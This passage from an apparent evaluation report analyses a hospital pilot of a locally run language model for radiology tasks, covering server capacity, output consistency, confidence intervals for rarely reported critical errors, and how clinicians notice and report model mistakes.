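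The server was busiest from eight to nine on the first morning, when it received 40 requests. It never handled more than two at once. A response of 1,400 tokens, including the reasoning, takes about a minute at the logged speed, so 40 would keep the server busy for about 40 minutes.

The hospital now offers the service to more than 10,000 employees. If 1,000 of them used it in the same hour, each sending about 1.8 requests as the pilot's doctors did on that first morning, the server would receive a request every two seconds. About 30 requests would be open at any moment if each still took a minute. In practice each would take longer, because simultaneous requests share the same processors, and slower responses would leave even more requests open. Each open request also needs memory beyond what the model itself uses, and when the server's memory runs out, new requests have to queue.

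The pilot never came close to that point. It showed that one server can support 22 radiologists, which is useful for a radiology department to know, but it provides little evidence that one server could handle the load from a whole hospital.

A one-week pilot can also easily miss a breakdown. If faults occur at random about once a month, roughly four weeks out of five will have none. Nowak and colleagues report no figures for failed requests or downtime, so the only evidence for system stability is the ratings and the response times.

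### Why the same request can get different answers

The pilot did not test output consistency. Nobody ran a set of reports several times or in several wordings. A doctor who submitted the same report twice may have noticed a difference, but the form had no question about it.

The most common cause of differing answers is sampling. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. If a model gives "twelve" a probability of 90% and "six" 10% after the words "Follow-up CT in", about one run in ten will recommend six months instead of twelve. A setting called temperature controls how much the software favours the most likely token, and at a temperature of zero it always picks "twelve". Nowak and colleagues do not mention the temperature in their description of the model and server.

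Sampling settings can greatly affect how consistent a model's output is across repeated runs. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) includes a test of RadMatch, a program that uses a language model to count the errors in a radiology report. Five runs gave identical scores for only 10% of the report pairs with default sampling, compared with 82% at a temperature of zero.

It fell short of 100% because of how servers do arithmetic. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and that the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. When two words are almost equally likely, the last digits determine which one the model picks.

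Load can affect output consistency as well as speed. *RadMatch* (2026) reports that rerunning the RadMatch program at a temperature of zero changed the error count for 0.5%, 0.5% and 24% of report pairs in three test sets. Changing the hardware or the number of simultaneous requests changed it for 7%, 13% and 26%. The program's average agreement with radiologists barely changed, so these differences matter mostly to someone reading a single report. There is little chance of seeing the effect of load on a server that never handles more than two requests at once.

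Servers also save work by storing their calculations for the opening of a request and reusing them when another request starts the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested models on 80 multi-step tasks at a temperature of zero, one request at a time. Without reuse, a second run matched the first in every token. Turning reuse on changed the course of 36% to 91% of the tasks, depending on the model and the server software. Compressing one small model from 16 bits per parameter to four raised its share of changed tasks from 37.4% to 82.5%.

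Those percentages would overestimate the rate for a radiology impression, because each task involved about ten requests and an early change affected everything after it. The researchers also tested compressed models only on llama.cpp, a different serving program from the one in Bonn. On school mathematics problems, reuse turned some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy. Still, the ten Bonn templates begin every request with the same long instructions, and servers reuse this kind of opening.

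Answers can also vary with context. If a doctor pastes a second patient's report into a chat that already contains the first, the model receives both, and its answer may differ from the one it would give in a new chat. The doctor's wording can change the answer too, even when the meaning stays the same.

Finally, the model itself can change. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that cloud providers may replace a model without changing its name. A hospital that runs its own copy, as Bonn does, decides when to switch.

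### Counting disagreements

The simplest way to measure output consistency is to run the same input several times. If an error appears in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in k runs is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers often stop at three runs, which gives a 14% chance of seeing an error that appears in 5% of runs. Ten runs raise that chance to 40%.

If a server always returns the same output for the same input, repeating the input adds no information, because an error will appear either in every run or in none. Testing how close the model was to a different answer requires changing the input.

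In *Comparative assessment of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 for structured ultrasound reporting*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a model from the same family as the Bonn pilot's in June 2025, a month before the pilot. They had DeepSeek-R1 convert each of 215 free-text ultrasound reports about masses near the ovaries into a structured report three times, at a temperature of 0.7. Senior radiologists graded the results as complete and free of errors, incomplete but free of errors, or badly structured or wrong.

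All three drafts got the same grade for 175 reports (81.4%). In each of the other 40, at least one draft must have fallen short of the top grade. The main result for DeepSeek-R1 is that only 3.3% of reports fell short, because the researchers used the majority result of the three drafts. But a doctor who asks once gets a single draft, and at least 47 of the 645 drafts (7%) must have fallen short.

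Studies often summarise consistency with kappa, a statistic that adjusts for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa can be very low despite high agreement when almost all outputs fall into one category. Suppose two runs each give the top grade to 95% of reports. They would agree on 90.5% by chance, so an actual agreement of 91% gives a kappa of only about 0.05. This is why Zhang and colleagues report a kappa of only 0.138 alongside their 81.4% agreement, and they rightly advise readers to rely on the simple percentage.

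When answers are spread more evenly, kappa is more informative. *Performance of ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, and DeepSeek-R1* had each model classify suspicious findings from mammography reports three times. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with itself much more (kappa 0.824) than different models and radiologists agreed with one another on the same detailed categories (kappa 0.09 to 0.40). *Separating LLM repeatability from expert concordance in radiomics quality assessment* (Yang, Meng and Shen, 2026) adds that agreement with experts in one run does not show that a second run would agree too.

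A test with reworded inputs should also include reruns of the same wording. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) put 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu to both models, repeatedly in identical words and in several reformulations. For 13 of the 15 questions, GPT-5's answers varied slightly less across reformulations than across identical prompts. Gemini 3 Flash showed no clear difference. Without the identical reruns, the variation would have looked like an effect of wording.

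Whatever the inputs, a stability test should compare clinical content, such as the diagnosis, the side of the body, the size of a finding and the recommendation, because two impressions can share almost no sentences and lead to the same treatment, or be identical except that one has "left" where the other has "right".

### The Finnish health records

The best evidence on whether rewording a question changes a model's answer comes from *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), which tested open models on a closed local system, much as a hospital like Bonn would run them. The models used the records of 183 patients who had been screened or treated for breast cancer to answer 1,664 questions, such as whether a patient had received drug treatment before surgery. An oncologist had already answered every question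 from the same records. Each question came in two wordings with the same meaning.

The most accurate model, Llama-3.1-70B, answered 95.3% of the questions correctly in the first wording. A program flagged the other 78 answers as wrong, and an oncologist reviewed them. Fifteen were actually correct, 15 contained errors of no clinical importance, and 48 (about 3% of all answers) contained clinically significant errors.

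The model's two answers agreed in meaning for 97.3% of the questions. In 16 of the 1,664 pairs, just under 1%, one answer was right and the other contained a clinically significant error. A doctor who asked one of those questions would get the correct answer or the dangerous one depending on wording that should not matter.

Rewording a question also has limits as a safety check. At least 32 of the 48 clinically significant errors under the first wording were followed by a wrong answer under the second, so comparing the two answers would not have reliably exposed them.

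The study probably overstates the models' stability somewhat. The oncologist answered 1,927 questions twice, two months apart, and gave the same answer to 87.4% of them. The researchers dropped the rest, so the test contains only questions clear enough for a specialist to answer the same way twice. The prompts also listed the permitted answers, which leaves less room for variation than writing an impression does. The researchers used a fixed setting that always gave the same output for the same input, so the 97.3% measures only the effect of wording. Ordinary sampling would add variation between reruns.

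Saukkoriipi and colleagues also found that compressing a model can affect it unpredictably. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 95.3% to 92.1% at four bits per parameter but to 65.1% at eight, although eight bits preserve more precision. A model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs fell from 94.8% to 81.3% at four bits and 11.2% at eight. Bonn used a different compression method, so its results can't be predicted from these figures, but a hospital has to test the compressed version it will use.

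### Consistently wrong answers

In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (May 2026), Wind, Nguyen and colleagues examined how much a model's answers depend on what it receives along with the question. They gave 34 open models the same 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions. Beforehand, a radiologist had marked every answer option that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm if someone acted on it. Choosing a marked option that was wrong counted as a high-risk error.

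They also ran each question repeatedly, usually 20 times per model, to see how consistently the model gave the same answer. The last column of the table gives the share of questions on which a model gave the same harmful wrong answer in nearly every run (in practice, at least 18 of 20).

| What the model received besides the question | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Harmful errors repeated in nearly every run |
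|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| A radiologist's short explanation supporting the right answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Passages retrieved from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| An evidence report from a multi-step search of Radiopaedia | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| As much retrieved text as the model could take | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

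Adding one distracting sentence lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points but raised high-risk errors by about a third. The multi-step search was more accurate than simple retrieval, so a hospital that tracked only accuracy would have counted it as an improvement, but it also made firmly repeated harmful errors more common.

The last column matters most for output consistency. On a scale where 100 means that every run gave the same answer, models without extra material averaged 94.9 when they were right and 87.8 when they made a high-risk error. A doctor who asked again would therefore seldom discover the error. Taking the majority answer of repeated runs helped only slightly. In a test of eight models without extra material, it raised accuracy from 79.3% to 80.0% and cut high-risk errors from 9.4% to 9.1%.

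Wind and colleagues conclude that safety depends more on the conditions of use than on the model. In their analysis, the condition accounted for 43% of the variation in accuracy and the model's family (such as Llama or Qwen) for 9%. This comparison overstates the difference. Two of the six conditions included an explanation written by someone who knew the right answer, which no hospital can supply, and accuracy in the other four ranged only from 73.5% to 78.1%. The 9% also excludes differences between large and small models of the same family.

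The rate of high-risk errors also depends on who labels the options. A second radiologist marked 69% of the options as high-risk, compared with 33% for the first, so the error rates would have been higher with the second radiologist's labels.

The Bonn templates vary in this respect. The summary of the rules in the guideline template is closer to the helpful explanation than to a bare question, though it doesn't favour one answer. The impressions template supplies only the report and instructions. The text a doctor pastes in is also part of the condition, and it changed with every request.

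### When the hospital changes the model

Nowak and colleagues expect newer open models to be faster and more precise than the one in their pilot. They name two smaller ones, GPT-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, that could run on part of the same server. The speed gain is very likely, because a smaller model needs less computation and less data transfer between processors.

The gain in quality is plausible but less certain. In the test by Wind and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, answered 88.4% of the questions correctly without extra material and made high-risk errors on 5.5%. Mistral Large 3, a model of about the same size from December 2025, scored 82.9% and 7.5%. Gemma 4 31B, from April 2026, scored 86.9% and 5.0% with less than a twentieth of DeepSeek-R1's parameters. The test had only 200 questions, so DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma differ by three questions on accuracy and one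 on high-risk errors. A hospital could therefore get similar results from a much cheaper model, but it cannot assume that a newer model will give fewer dangerous answers.

Individual answers change even when the average stays the same. *All Models are Wrong, Some are Annotated* used GPT-5.2 to label files in biomedical databases. Repeating the run changed about 4.6% of the labels, changing the prompt changed 8–9%, and switching between GPT-5.2 and a smaller variant changed 11.4–13.6%. A department that has learned where the old model tends to make mistakes may check the wrong sentences after an upgrade.

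Wind and colleagues advise hospitals not to record a model upgrade as a safety improvement until they have repeated the measurement on their own cases. Bonn can repeat its measurement of system stability, because the logs give response times at a known load and the surrounding software can stay the same when the model changes. It has no July 2025 figure for output consistency, so the pilot provides no baseline for judging whether a replacement model's answers are more or less consistent than DeepSeek-R1's.

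## What error rates are compatible with the few critical errors reported?

The doctors in Bonn reported few critical errors, meaning mistakes that could harm a patient if uncorrected. They answered the question about errors 92 times, once for each template they had used, and reported at least one error in seven of those answers. The counts in the table come from Nowak and colleagues, and the last column adds a 95% confidence interval for each true share.

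| Template | Users | Reported one error | Reported several | Share of users reporting any | Compatible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion generation (impressions) | 16 | 1 | 2 | 19% | 4–46% |
| Report correction and improvement | 18 | 1 | 1 | 11% | 1–35% |
| ICD-10 coding | 9 | 1 | 0 | 11% | 0.3–48% |
| CT report structuring | 5 | 1 | 0 | 20% | 0.5–72% |
| Linguistic correction | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0–21% |
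| Guideline recommendation | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0–26% |
| Follow-up comparison | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0–35% |
| Simplification | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0–35% |
| Email generation | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0–45% |
| Translation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0–78% |

### Shares of users, not of outputs

At the end of the week, 19% of the doctors who had used the impressions template recalled at least one critical error. This doesn't mean that 19% of the impressions contained one, because a doctor who found one dangerous mistake in thirty impressions gave the same answer as a doctor whose only impression was wrong. The paper's results table is headed "Observed Critical Errors", so a reader could easily mistake the 81.2% under "None" for the share of impressions without an error.

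An error rate for the template would require the number of outputs, which the paper does not report.

AI companies have published figures with the same problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses a safety test that Anthropic reported for Claude 2. Four of 328 prompts (about 1.2%) led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But the testers had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the published account does not give the number of harmful ones. Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response is the one that matters to them, and nobody outside the company can calculate it.

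According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators advise companies not to estimate how common a side effect is from voluntary reports. Bonn's survey is a better basis for an estimate because all 22 participants completed it. The Bonn paper therefore supports an error rate per user, but not per output.

### How to find the compatible range

If 10% of all doctors like these would report a critical error after a week with the impressions template, a group of 16 would include three or more such doctors about 21% of the time, so the Bonn result would not be unusual. If the true share were 40%, a group of 16 would include three or fewer about 6.5% of the time. That is unlikely, but not enough to rule out a share of 40%.

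An exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval applies this reasoning in both directions to find the lowest and highest true shares at which the result is not too improbable. If the true share were 4%, three or more reports would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 46%, three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. The 95% interval for impressions therefore runs from 4% to 46%. The same calculation for report correction, with 2 of 18, gives 1% to 35%.

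Many textbooks teach a quicker formula, which adds and subtracts a margin from the observed share. For 3 of 16 doctors it gives a range from −0.4% to 38%, although a share cannot be negative. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) tested this formula on simulated data. With samples below 50 and true shares close to 100%, the interval often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and occasionally 60% or less, instead of the intended 95%. The formula behaves the same way close to 0%, where error rates usually lie. Exact intervals always reached 95% but were a little wide. The Wilson interval, which Anglin also recommends, gives 7% to 43% for impressions. With 16 users, the choice between exact and Wilson intervals hardly matters, because the upper limit of both is at least six times the lower limit.

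### When nobody reports an error

Thirteen doctors used the linguistic correction template and none reported a critical error. This result is compatible with a true share of 10% of doctors who would report one, since the chance that all thirteen report none would then be 0.9¹³, or 25%.

If a share p of users would report an error, the chance that none of n users reports one is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that cannot be ruled out at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%, so it equals 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this formula for small first trials of new treatments. It gives 21% for 13 users, 35% for 7 users and 78% for 2 users. So although the two doctors who translated texts had no trouble, the system could still produce a critical error for three in four users.

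For larger samples, the formula reduces to 3 divided by n, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were claiming operations without any complications, and limited it to more than 30 patients. At 30 patients the rule gives 10% and the exact formula 9.5%. At 13 users the rule gives 23%, which is still tolerable, but at two users it gives an impossible 150%. For a larger study with 300 outputs and no errors, it puts the true rate below about 1%.

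*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends considering how thorough the search for harm was, as well as the number of users. The formula assumes that somebody noticed and reported every error, but in Bonn only the users were looking for errors. If they missed some, the true upper limits are higher than those in the table.

Finding no harm among seven people can still be useful. Carter and Woolson give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. If seven patients receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the true rate is below 31%. The treatment then deserves a proper trial, though seven patients are too few to show that it eliminates hearing loss. Similarly, seven doctors in Bonn used the simplification template and seven used the follow-up template without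 reporting a critical error, which is a good reason to keep testing both.

The upper limits are a poor basis for comparing templates. The upper limit is 78% for translation and 46% for impressions, so a manager who ranked the templates by their worst case would ban translation first, only because fewer people tried it. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that rule-of-three limits can make comparisons between options incoherent in this way.

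### From users to outputs

To estimate how many dangerous drafts to expect in a year, a hospital needs the error rate per output. The survey answers give a minimum number of errors, but not this rate. One doctor reported a single critical error in an impression and two reported several. Several means at least two, so the template made at least five critical errors.

If all 16 users of the template chose the lowest band on the form, 1 to 5 times, they generated between 16 and 80 impressions, and five errors would mean a rate between 6% and 31%. The upper figure is slightly too high, because a doctor who saw errors in two impressions must have generated at least two. If all 16 had instead chosen the top band, more than 20 times, they would have generated at least 336 impressions, and five errors would mean a rate of 1.5% or less. There may have been more than five errors, though, because "several"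 has no upper limit on the form.

The server logs give a rough lower limit on the error rate. The busiest hour had 40 requests, so five ten-hour working days would have produced at most 2,000 requests across all templates. If all of them had been for impressions, five errors would be a rate of 0.25%. The real rate must have been higher, since the doctors also used nine other templates and most hours were quieter.

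The reported errors are compatible with any rate from about one impression in three to well under one in a hundred. A hospital could accept the lowest rates if doctors check the drafts, but could not responsibly use the system at the highest. Nowak and colleagues already have the answers about frequency of use, which would remove most of this uncertainty.

The same is true of the templates without errors. If the 13 doctors who used linguistic correction corrected one text each, the upper limit on the error rate per text is 21%. It falls to 4.5% if they corrected five each and to 1.1% if they corrected 21 each.

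### Are source-anchored tasks safer?

Nowak and colleagues' main conclusion about safety is that source-anchored tasks, such as translation, simplification and grammar correction, led to fewer critical errors than open-ended generation, such as writing impressions.

These three templates had 22 users between them (counting a doctor once for each template), and none reported a critical error, compared with 3 of the 16 users of the impressions template. If the template made no difference, the probability that all three reports would come from the impressions group is 6.6%, by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. This is just above the usual 5% threshold for significance, but close enough to take seriously.

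However, the abstract also counts report correction as source-anchored, and 2 of that task's 18 users reported critical errors. Including it makes the comparison 2 of 40 against 3 of 16 and raises the p-value to 0.13. CT structuring surely belongs in the source-anchored group too, because its prompt tells the model to transfer the dictation "1-to-1" into a list. One of its five users reported a critical error, so adding it makes the comparison 3 of 45 against 3 of 16, with a p-value of 0.18.

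CT structuring has the highest share of users reporting a critical error, at 20%, but this is one doctor out of five, which is weak evidence. The abstract states that impressions had the highest frequency of critical errors, but this is true only of the number of users who reported one, not of their share.

The comparison between impressions and report correction is the fairest in the table because these templates had the most users. The p-value is 0.65, so if the true rates were equal, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about two times in three. A study would need about 340 users per template to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 19% and 11%.

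The contrast looks sharper in the paper than it is, partly because the caption to the error chart lists impressions as the only task with multiple critical errors. According to both the results table and the main text, a doctor also reported several critical errors in report correction.

The open-ended templates do not fit the pattern very well either. A guideline recommendation adds a next step to the doctor's text, a follow-up report adds an inference that old findings are stable, and an email adds whole sentences. These three templates also had 22 users between them, and none reported a critical error. Grouping them with impressions and coding gives 4 reports from 47 users (8.5%) for the open-ended tasks and 3 from 45 (6.7%) for the source-anchored tasks.

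Nowak and colleagues could reasonably reply that the prompt's rules tightly constrain the guideline template, and their introduction does mention "source-anchored or constrained tasks". But if the boundary can move after the results are known, the templates that did well will tend to end up on the same side of it.

### What still favours the claim

The claim may still be true. A model that corrects grammar has little opportunity to add a diagnosis, but one that writes an impression must select the findings that matter and may select the wrong ones. The quality ratings also support the claim.

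The clean results are also evidence, and Kaur's approach measures its strength by comparing how probable those results would be under two hypotheses. Suppose that the share of users who would report a critical error in linguistic correction is either 19%, as for impressions, or 5%. Thirteen clean answers are 7.6 times as probable at 5% as at 19%, which is respectable evidence for a week's work. For translation, with two clean answers, the ratio is only 1.4, and a single report of a critical error would have outweighed it.

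Evidence from other fields makes the claim more plausible. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a review of 11 studies, found the highest ratings for educating patients and carers and for extracting information from text, and the lowest for diagnosis and choice of treatment. But only two of the studies measured errors, so this evidence is mostly about how good the outputs seemed to the people rating them.

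Using such background knowledge is legitimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that people who have seen no events should be candid about what else they know, and that a worst-case limit meant to be conservative can backfire when it is used in a later decision. Suppose a hospital's earlier experience with grammar tools is worth about as much as a trial with 20 users, one of whom reported a critical error. Its best guess for the share of users affected is then 5%, and it can be 95% sure that the share is below about 15%. Thirteen answers reporting no critical error lower the best guess to 3% and the limit to 9%. Two such answers, as for translation, lower the limit only to 13%, so anyone who believes the translation template is safe must be relying mainly on evidence from outside the pilot.

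Giving a model a source text to work from does not by itself make errors rare. In *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models*, the model turned transcripts of nurses' speech into structured notes, a task much like structuring a dictated CT report. Even when a person had typed the transcript, an automated check found unsupported content in 28 of 327 outputs (8.6%). Much of that content was presumably harmless, so this is not a critical error rate. But unlike the Bonn paper, the study gives a denominator, and the 95% interval for the rate is fairly narrow, at 6% to 12%.

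### How many outputs it takes to see a rare error

The formula for a clean result also shows how many outputs a study needs for a good chance of at least one error. As with repeated runs of the same input, that chance is 1 minus the chance of a clean result. A study needs the following number of outputs for a 95% chance of at least one error.

| True error rate | Outputs needed | Weeks needed at 80 outputs a week |
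|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1 |
| 1% | 299 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 37 |

If the 16 users of the impressions template had each produced five outputs a week, the weekly total would have been 80. A one-week pilot of that size would probably catch an error that occurs in 5% of impressions, but it would have only a 55% chance of catching one that occurs in 1%, and an 8% chance for one that occurs in 0.1%. A department that generates 200 impressions every working day would meet an error with a 0.1% rate about once a week.

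Showing that one system makes fewer errors than another takes far more outputs than seeing a single error. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 prompts for each of two models to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 1% to 0.5%.

### Several outputs from the same doctor

All these numbers assume that the outputs are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in the next. Independence is unlikely when the same doctor produces several outputs. A doctor who reads brain scans all week pastes in similar reports, often with the same abbreviations, and a template that fails on one report will probably fail on the next. The doctor also applies the same idea of what counts as critical to each output.

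All the reported errors in Bonn came from three doctors, which is a slight hint that errors cluster by doctor. If each of the 16 users had generated five impressions and five errors had fallen at random among the 80, the errors would have come from three or fewer doctors only about 5% of the time. Uneven use could explain this just as well, since a doctor who generates thirty impressions will meet more errors than one who generates two.

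Statisticians correct for such clustering with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of outputs per doctor. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how similar one doctor's outputs are to each other, from 0 (no more similar than outputs from different doctors) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, roughly the number of independent outputs that would contain as much information.

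With 16 doctors and five impressions each, an intra-cluster correlation (ρ) of 0.1 gives a design effect of 1.4, so the 80 impressions carry about as much information as 57 independent ones. At a ρ of 0.5, they carry as much as about 27. If each doctor's impressions were either all right or all wrong, they would carry only as much as 16, one per doctor. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the same limit for patients who share a clinic.

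Ignoring the clustering makes results look more certain than they are. Anglin simulated data in which each person contributed about three texts. One common kind of confidence interval, calculated as if all the texts were independent, contained the true value about 92% of the time instead of 95%. The problem was worse when each person contributed about thirty texts.

Recruiting more doctors is therefore better than asking the same doctors for more outputs. At a ρ of 0.1, 300 outputs from 60 doctors are equivalent to about 214 independent ones, while 300 outputs from 12 doctors are equivalent to about 88. Kaur cautions that the correction is only approximate when errors are rare, but the advantage of recruiting more doctors is not in doubt.

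At least 12 of the 22 doctors must have used both the impressions and report correction templates, since these had 16 and 18 users. The seven answers that reported a critical error could therefore have come from as few as three doctors or as many as seven. This means that between 14% and 32% of the participants encountered a critical error within a week. If there were only three, they may have been the doctors who checked most carefully or had the lowest threshold for calling an error critical. Nowak and colleagues could determine how many doctors there were from the survey forms, because every participant entered an email address.

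## How many errors do clinicians notice and report?

In seven survey answers in Bonn, doctors reported a critical error. For an error to appear in these results, a doctor had to check the model's output, notice the error, judge it critical, remember it until the survey and report it.

Moderate losses at each step add up quickly. Suppose a template produces 40 critical errors in a week. If the doctors properly check three quarters of the outputs, they can find at most 30. Suppose they notice 60% of those (18), judge two thirds of the noticed errors critical (12), remember three quarters of these (9) and report two thirds of what they remember (6). The survey would show 15% of the errors, although nobody was especially careless. These percentages are made up, but experiments give some idea of the real rates for noticing and judging errors.

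The count can also be too high, because a doctor may take a correct statement for an error, call a clumsy phrase critical, or blame the model for a gap in the text that the doctor pasted in. With only seven answers, two such reports would make a large difference. Missed errors probably outnumber these false reports, though, because an error is counted only if the doctor reports it. A doctor who rewrites half an impression may delete a dangerous sentence along with the clumsy ones and never think of it as an error.

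### Forty-seven ratings in Brussels

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a one-month pilot at the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. Doctors could rate each answer on the spot, so the pilot relied less on their memory. Twenty-eight senior physicians from nine specialties used an assistant inside the hospital's patient record system. The model, Qwen3-235B, ran on the hospital's own server and answered questions using the patient's documents. Eighteen physicians used it daily, and five stopped after trying it.

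The physicians' 482 conversations with the assistant contained 815 answers they could rate. They rated 47 (5.8%), 25 with a thumbs up and 22 with a thumbs down. They could also pick a reason from a list, and in nine ratings they picked an error: six omissions, two factual errors and one hallucination.

Doctors rated 47 of the 815 answers and reported nine errors. The error rate would be 1.1% only if all 768 unrated answers were free of errors, and 19% only if the rated answers were typical. Doctors tend to rate answers that are conspicuously bad or unusually helpful, so 19% is probably too high for errors that are easy to see. It is not a safe upper limit for all errors, because subtle ones would mostly be in answers that nobody rated.

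The paper prints all 47 ratings with their comments, and the comments show that the labels are unreliable:

- The one hallucination was a statement that the team was considering palliative care. The notes did not mention it, but the doctor added that it was true.
- One of the two factual errors was a missing family doctor, which is an omission.
- One doctor gave a thumbs up and then complained, after three exclamation marks, that the assistant had not accurately transcribed the details of an eye operation.
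- Another chose "accurate information" for an answer with advice on preventing osteoporosis that did not suit the patient's drug, tamoxifen.

Seven more ratings have comments that describe wrong or missing content. Adding them to the nine and removing the one about a true statement on palliative care gives fifteen, which would be 1.8% of all answers or 32% of the rated ones. Few of the fifteen would count as critical errors in Bonn. Clinicians could not use the list of reasons to distinguish a nuisance, such as a missing family doctor, from an error that could affect treatment, such as missing chemotherapy.

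After the pilot, the hospital offered the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people sent it 20,225 messages and left 190 ratings, so they rated fewer than 1% of the answers. Griot and colleagues attribute the pilot's higher rating rate to motivated volunteers who knew they were being observed.

This drop in ratings would distort any count of complaints. If the model had kept making the same number of errors per answer, and doctors had reported them in proportion to all their ratings, the reported error rate would have fallen to about a sixth of its earlier level. A hospital could easily mistake that for an improvement in the model.

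Some of the reasons that Griot and colleagues suggest for the lack of feedback also apply in Bonn. Doctors on a busy ward have little time, and they have no reason to comment on an answer that is good enough. Everyone in Bonn completed the survey, but each response covered a whole week, so the Bonn count depends on what participants remembered, whereas the Brussels count depends on whether users chose to click to give feedback.

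### Errors that the Bonn templates show and hide

Whether a doctor notices an error also depends on what the output includes. Some of the Bonn prompts make the model show the information it used, while others return only the finished text.

| Template | What the output shows the doctor | An error that is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| CT report structuring | A bold "MISSING" flag, with a request to confirm, under each heading the dictation skipped | The standard sentence about contrast medium, if the patient had none |
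| Follow-up comparison | A plan of what to treat as stable, and a closing list of changes | A forgotten finding that the report calls unchanged |
| Guideline recommendation | The risk factors in the report, or a statement that it mentions none | A wrong detail in the pasted report |
| ICD-10 coding | A quotation and a reason for each code | A diagnosis for which the model suggests no code |
| Report correction | A quotation for each comment | A mistake that the model does not comment on |
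| Impressions | The text alone | A finding that the impression leaves out |
| Linguistic correction | The corrected text, with no changes marked | A lost "no" or a changed number |
| Translation | The translated text alone | A wrong term in a language the doctor does not read |

The follow-up template treats whatever the notes leave out as unchanged. Suppose an old report describes an 8 mm liver lesion that measures 14 mm on the new scan. If the resident sees the growth but forgets to put it in the notes, the new report will falsely describe the lesion as stable.

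Before reading the report itself, the doctor can catch this error only in the short plan that the prompt makes the model write first. The plan should name the areas the model will treat as stable. The summary for the radiologist's review, at the end, lists only the changes. It will match the resident's notes exactly, so a resident in a hurry who checks only that list will find nothing wrong. None of the template's users reported a critical error, but that could mean either that none occurred or that nobody noticed one.

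The guideline template makes its assumption easier to see. When a report mentions no risk factors, the prompt instructs the model to write that it has therefore assumed a low risk. A radiologist who knows that the patient smokes can see from that line that the assumption is wrong.

Some errors being easier to notice could explain part of the pattern in the Bonn results. Three of the four templates with reported critical errors (report correction, coding and CT structuring) print quotations or flags that prompt users to check the output. Linguistic correction and translation return plain text, and nobody reported an error in either. But the impressions template also returns plain text and had the most reported errors, so this cannot explain the whole pattern.

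### What doctors do with wrong advice

A doctor who checks an output can still miss an error because the model's suggestion is persuasive. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Ankara University in which 20 radiology residents received 15 invented breast cases, written as reports without images. Each case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and half of the estimates were deliberately wrong. For each case, the researchers randomly assigned residents to see either the correct estimate or the wrong one.

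The ten residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases with a correct estimate and in 45.3% with a wrong one. For the cancers, the figures were 92% and 48%. The ten residents in their fourth or fifth year did about equally well with both (90.7% and 89.3%). The study had no cases without an estimate, so part of the gap could come from correct estimates helping the residents.

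The residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. Their median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1 among advanced residents and 3 among early ones. A resident with moderate confidence in a wrong answer is unlikely to report it as a critical error a few days later. Most participants in Bonn were residents, and the survey asked for their year of training, so Nowak and colleagues could check whether the error reports came mainly from the more experienced ones.

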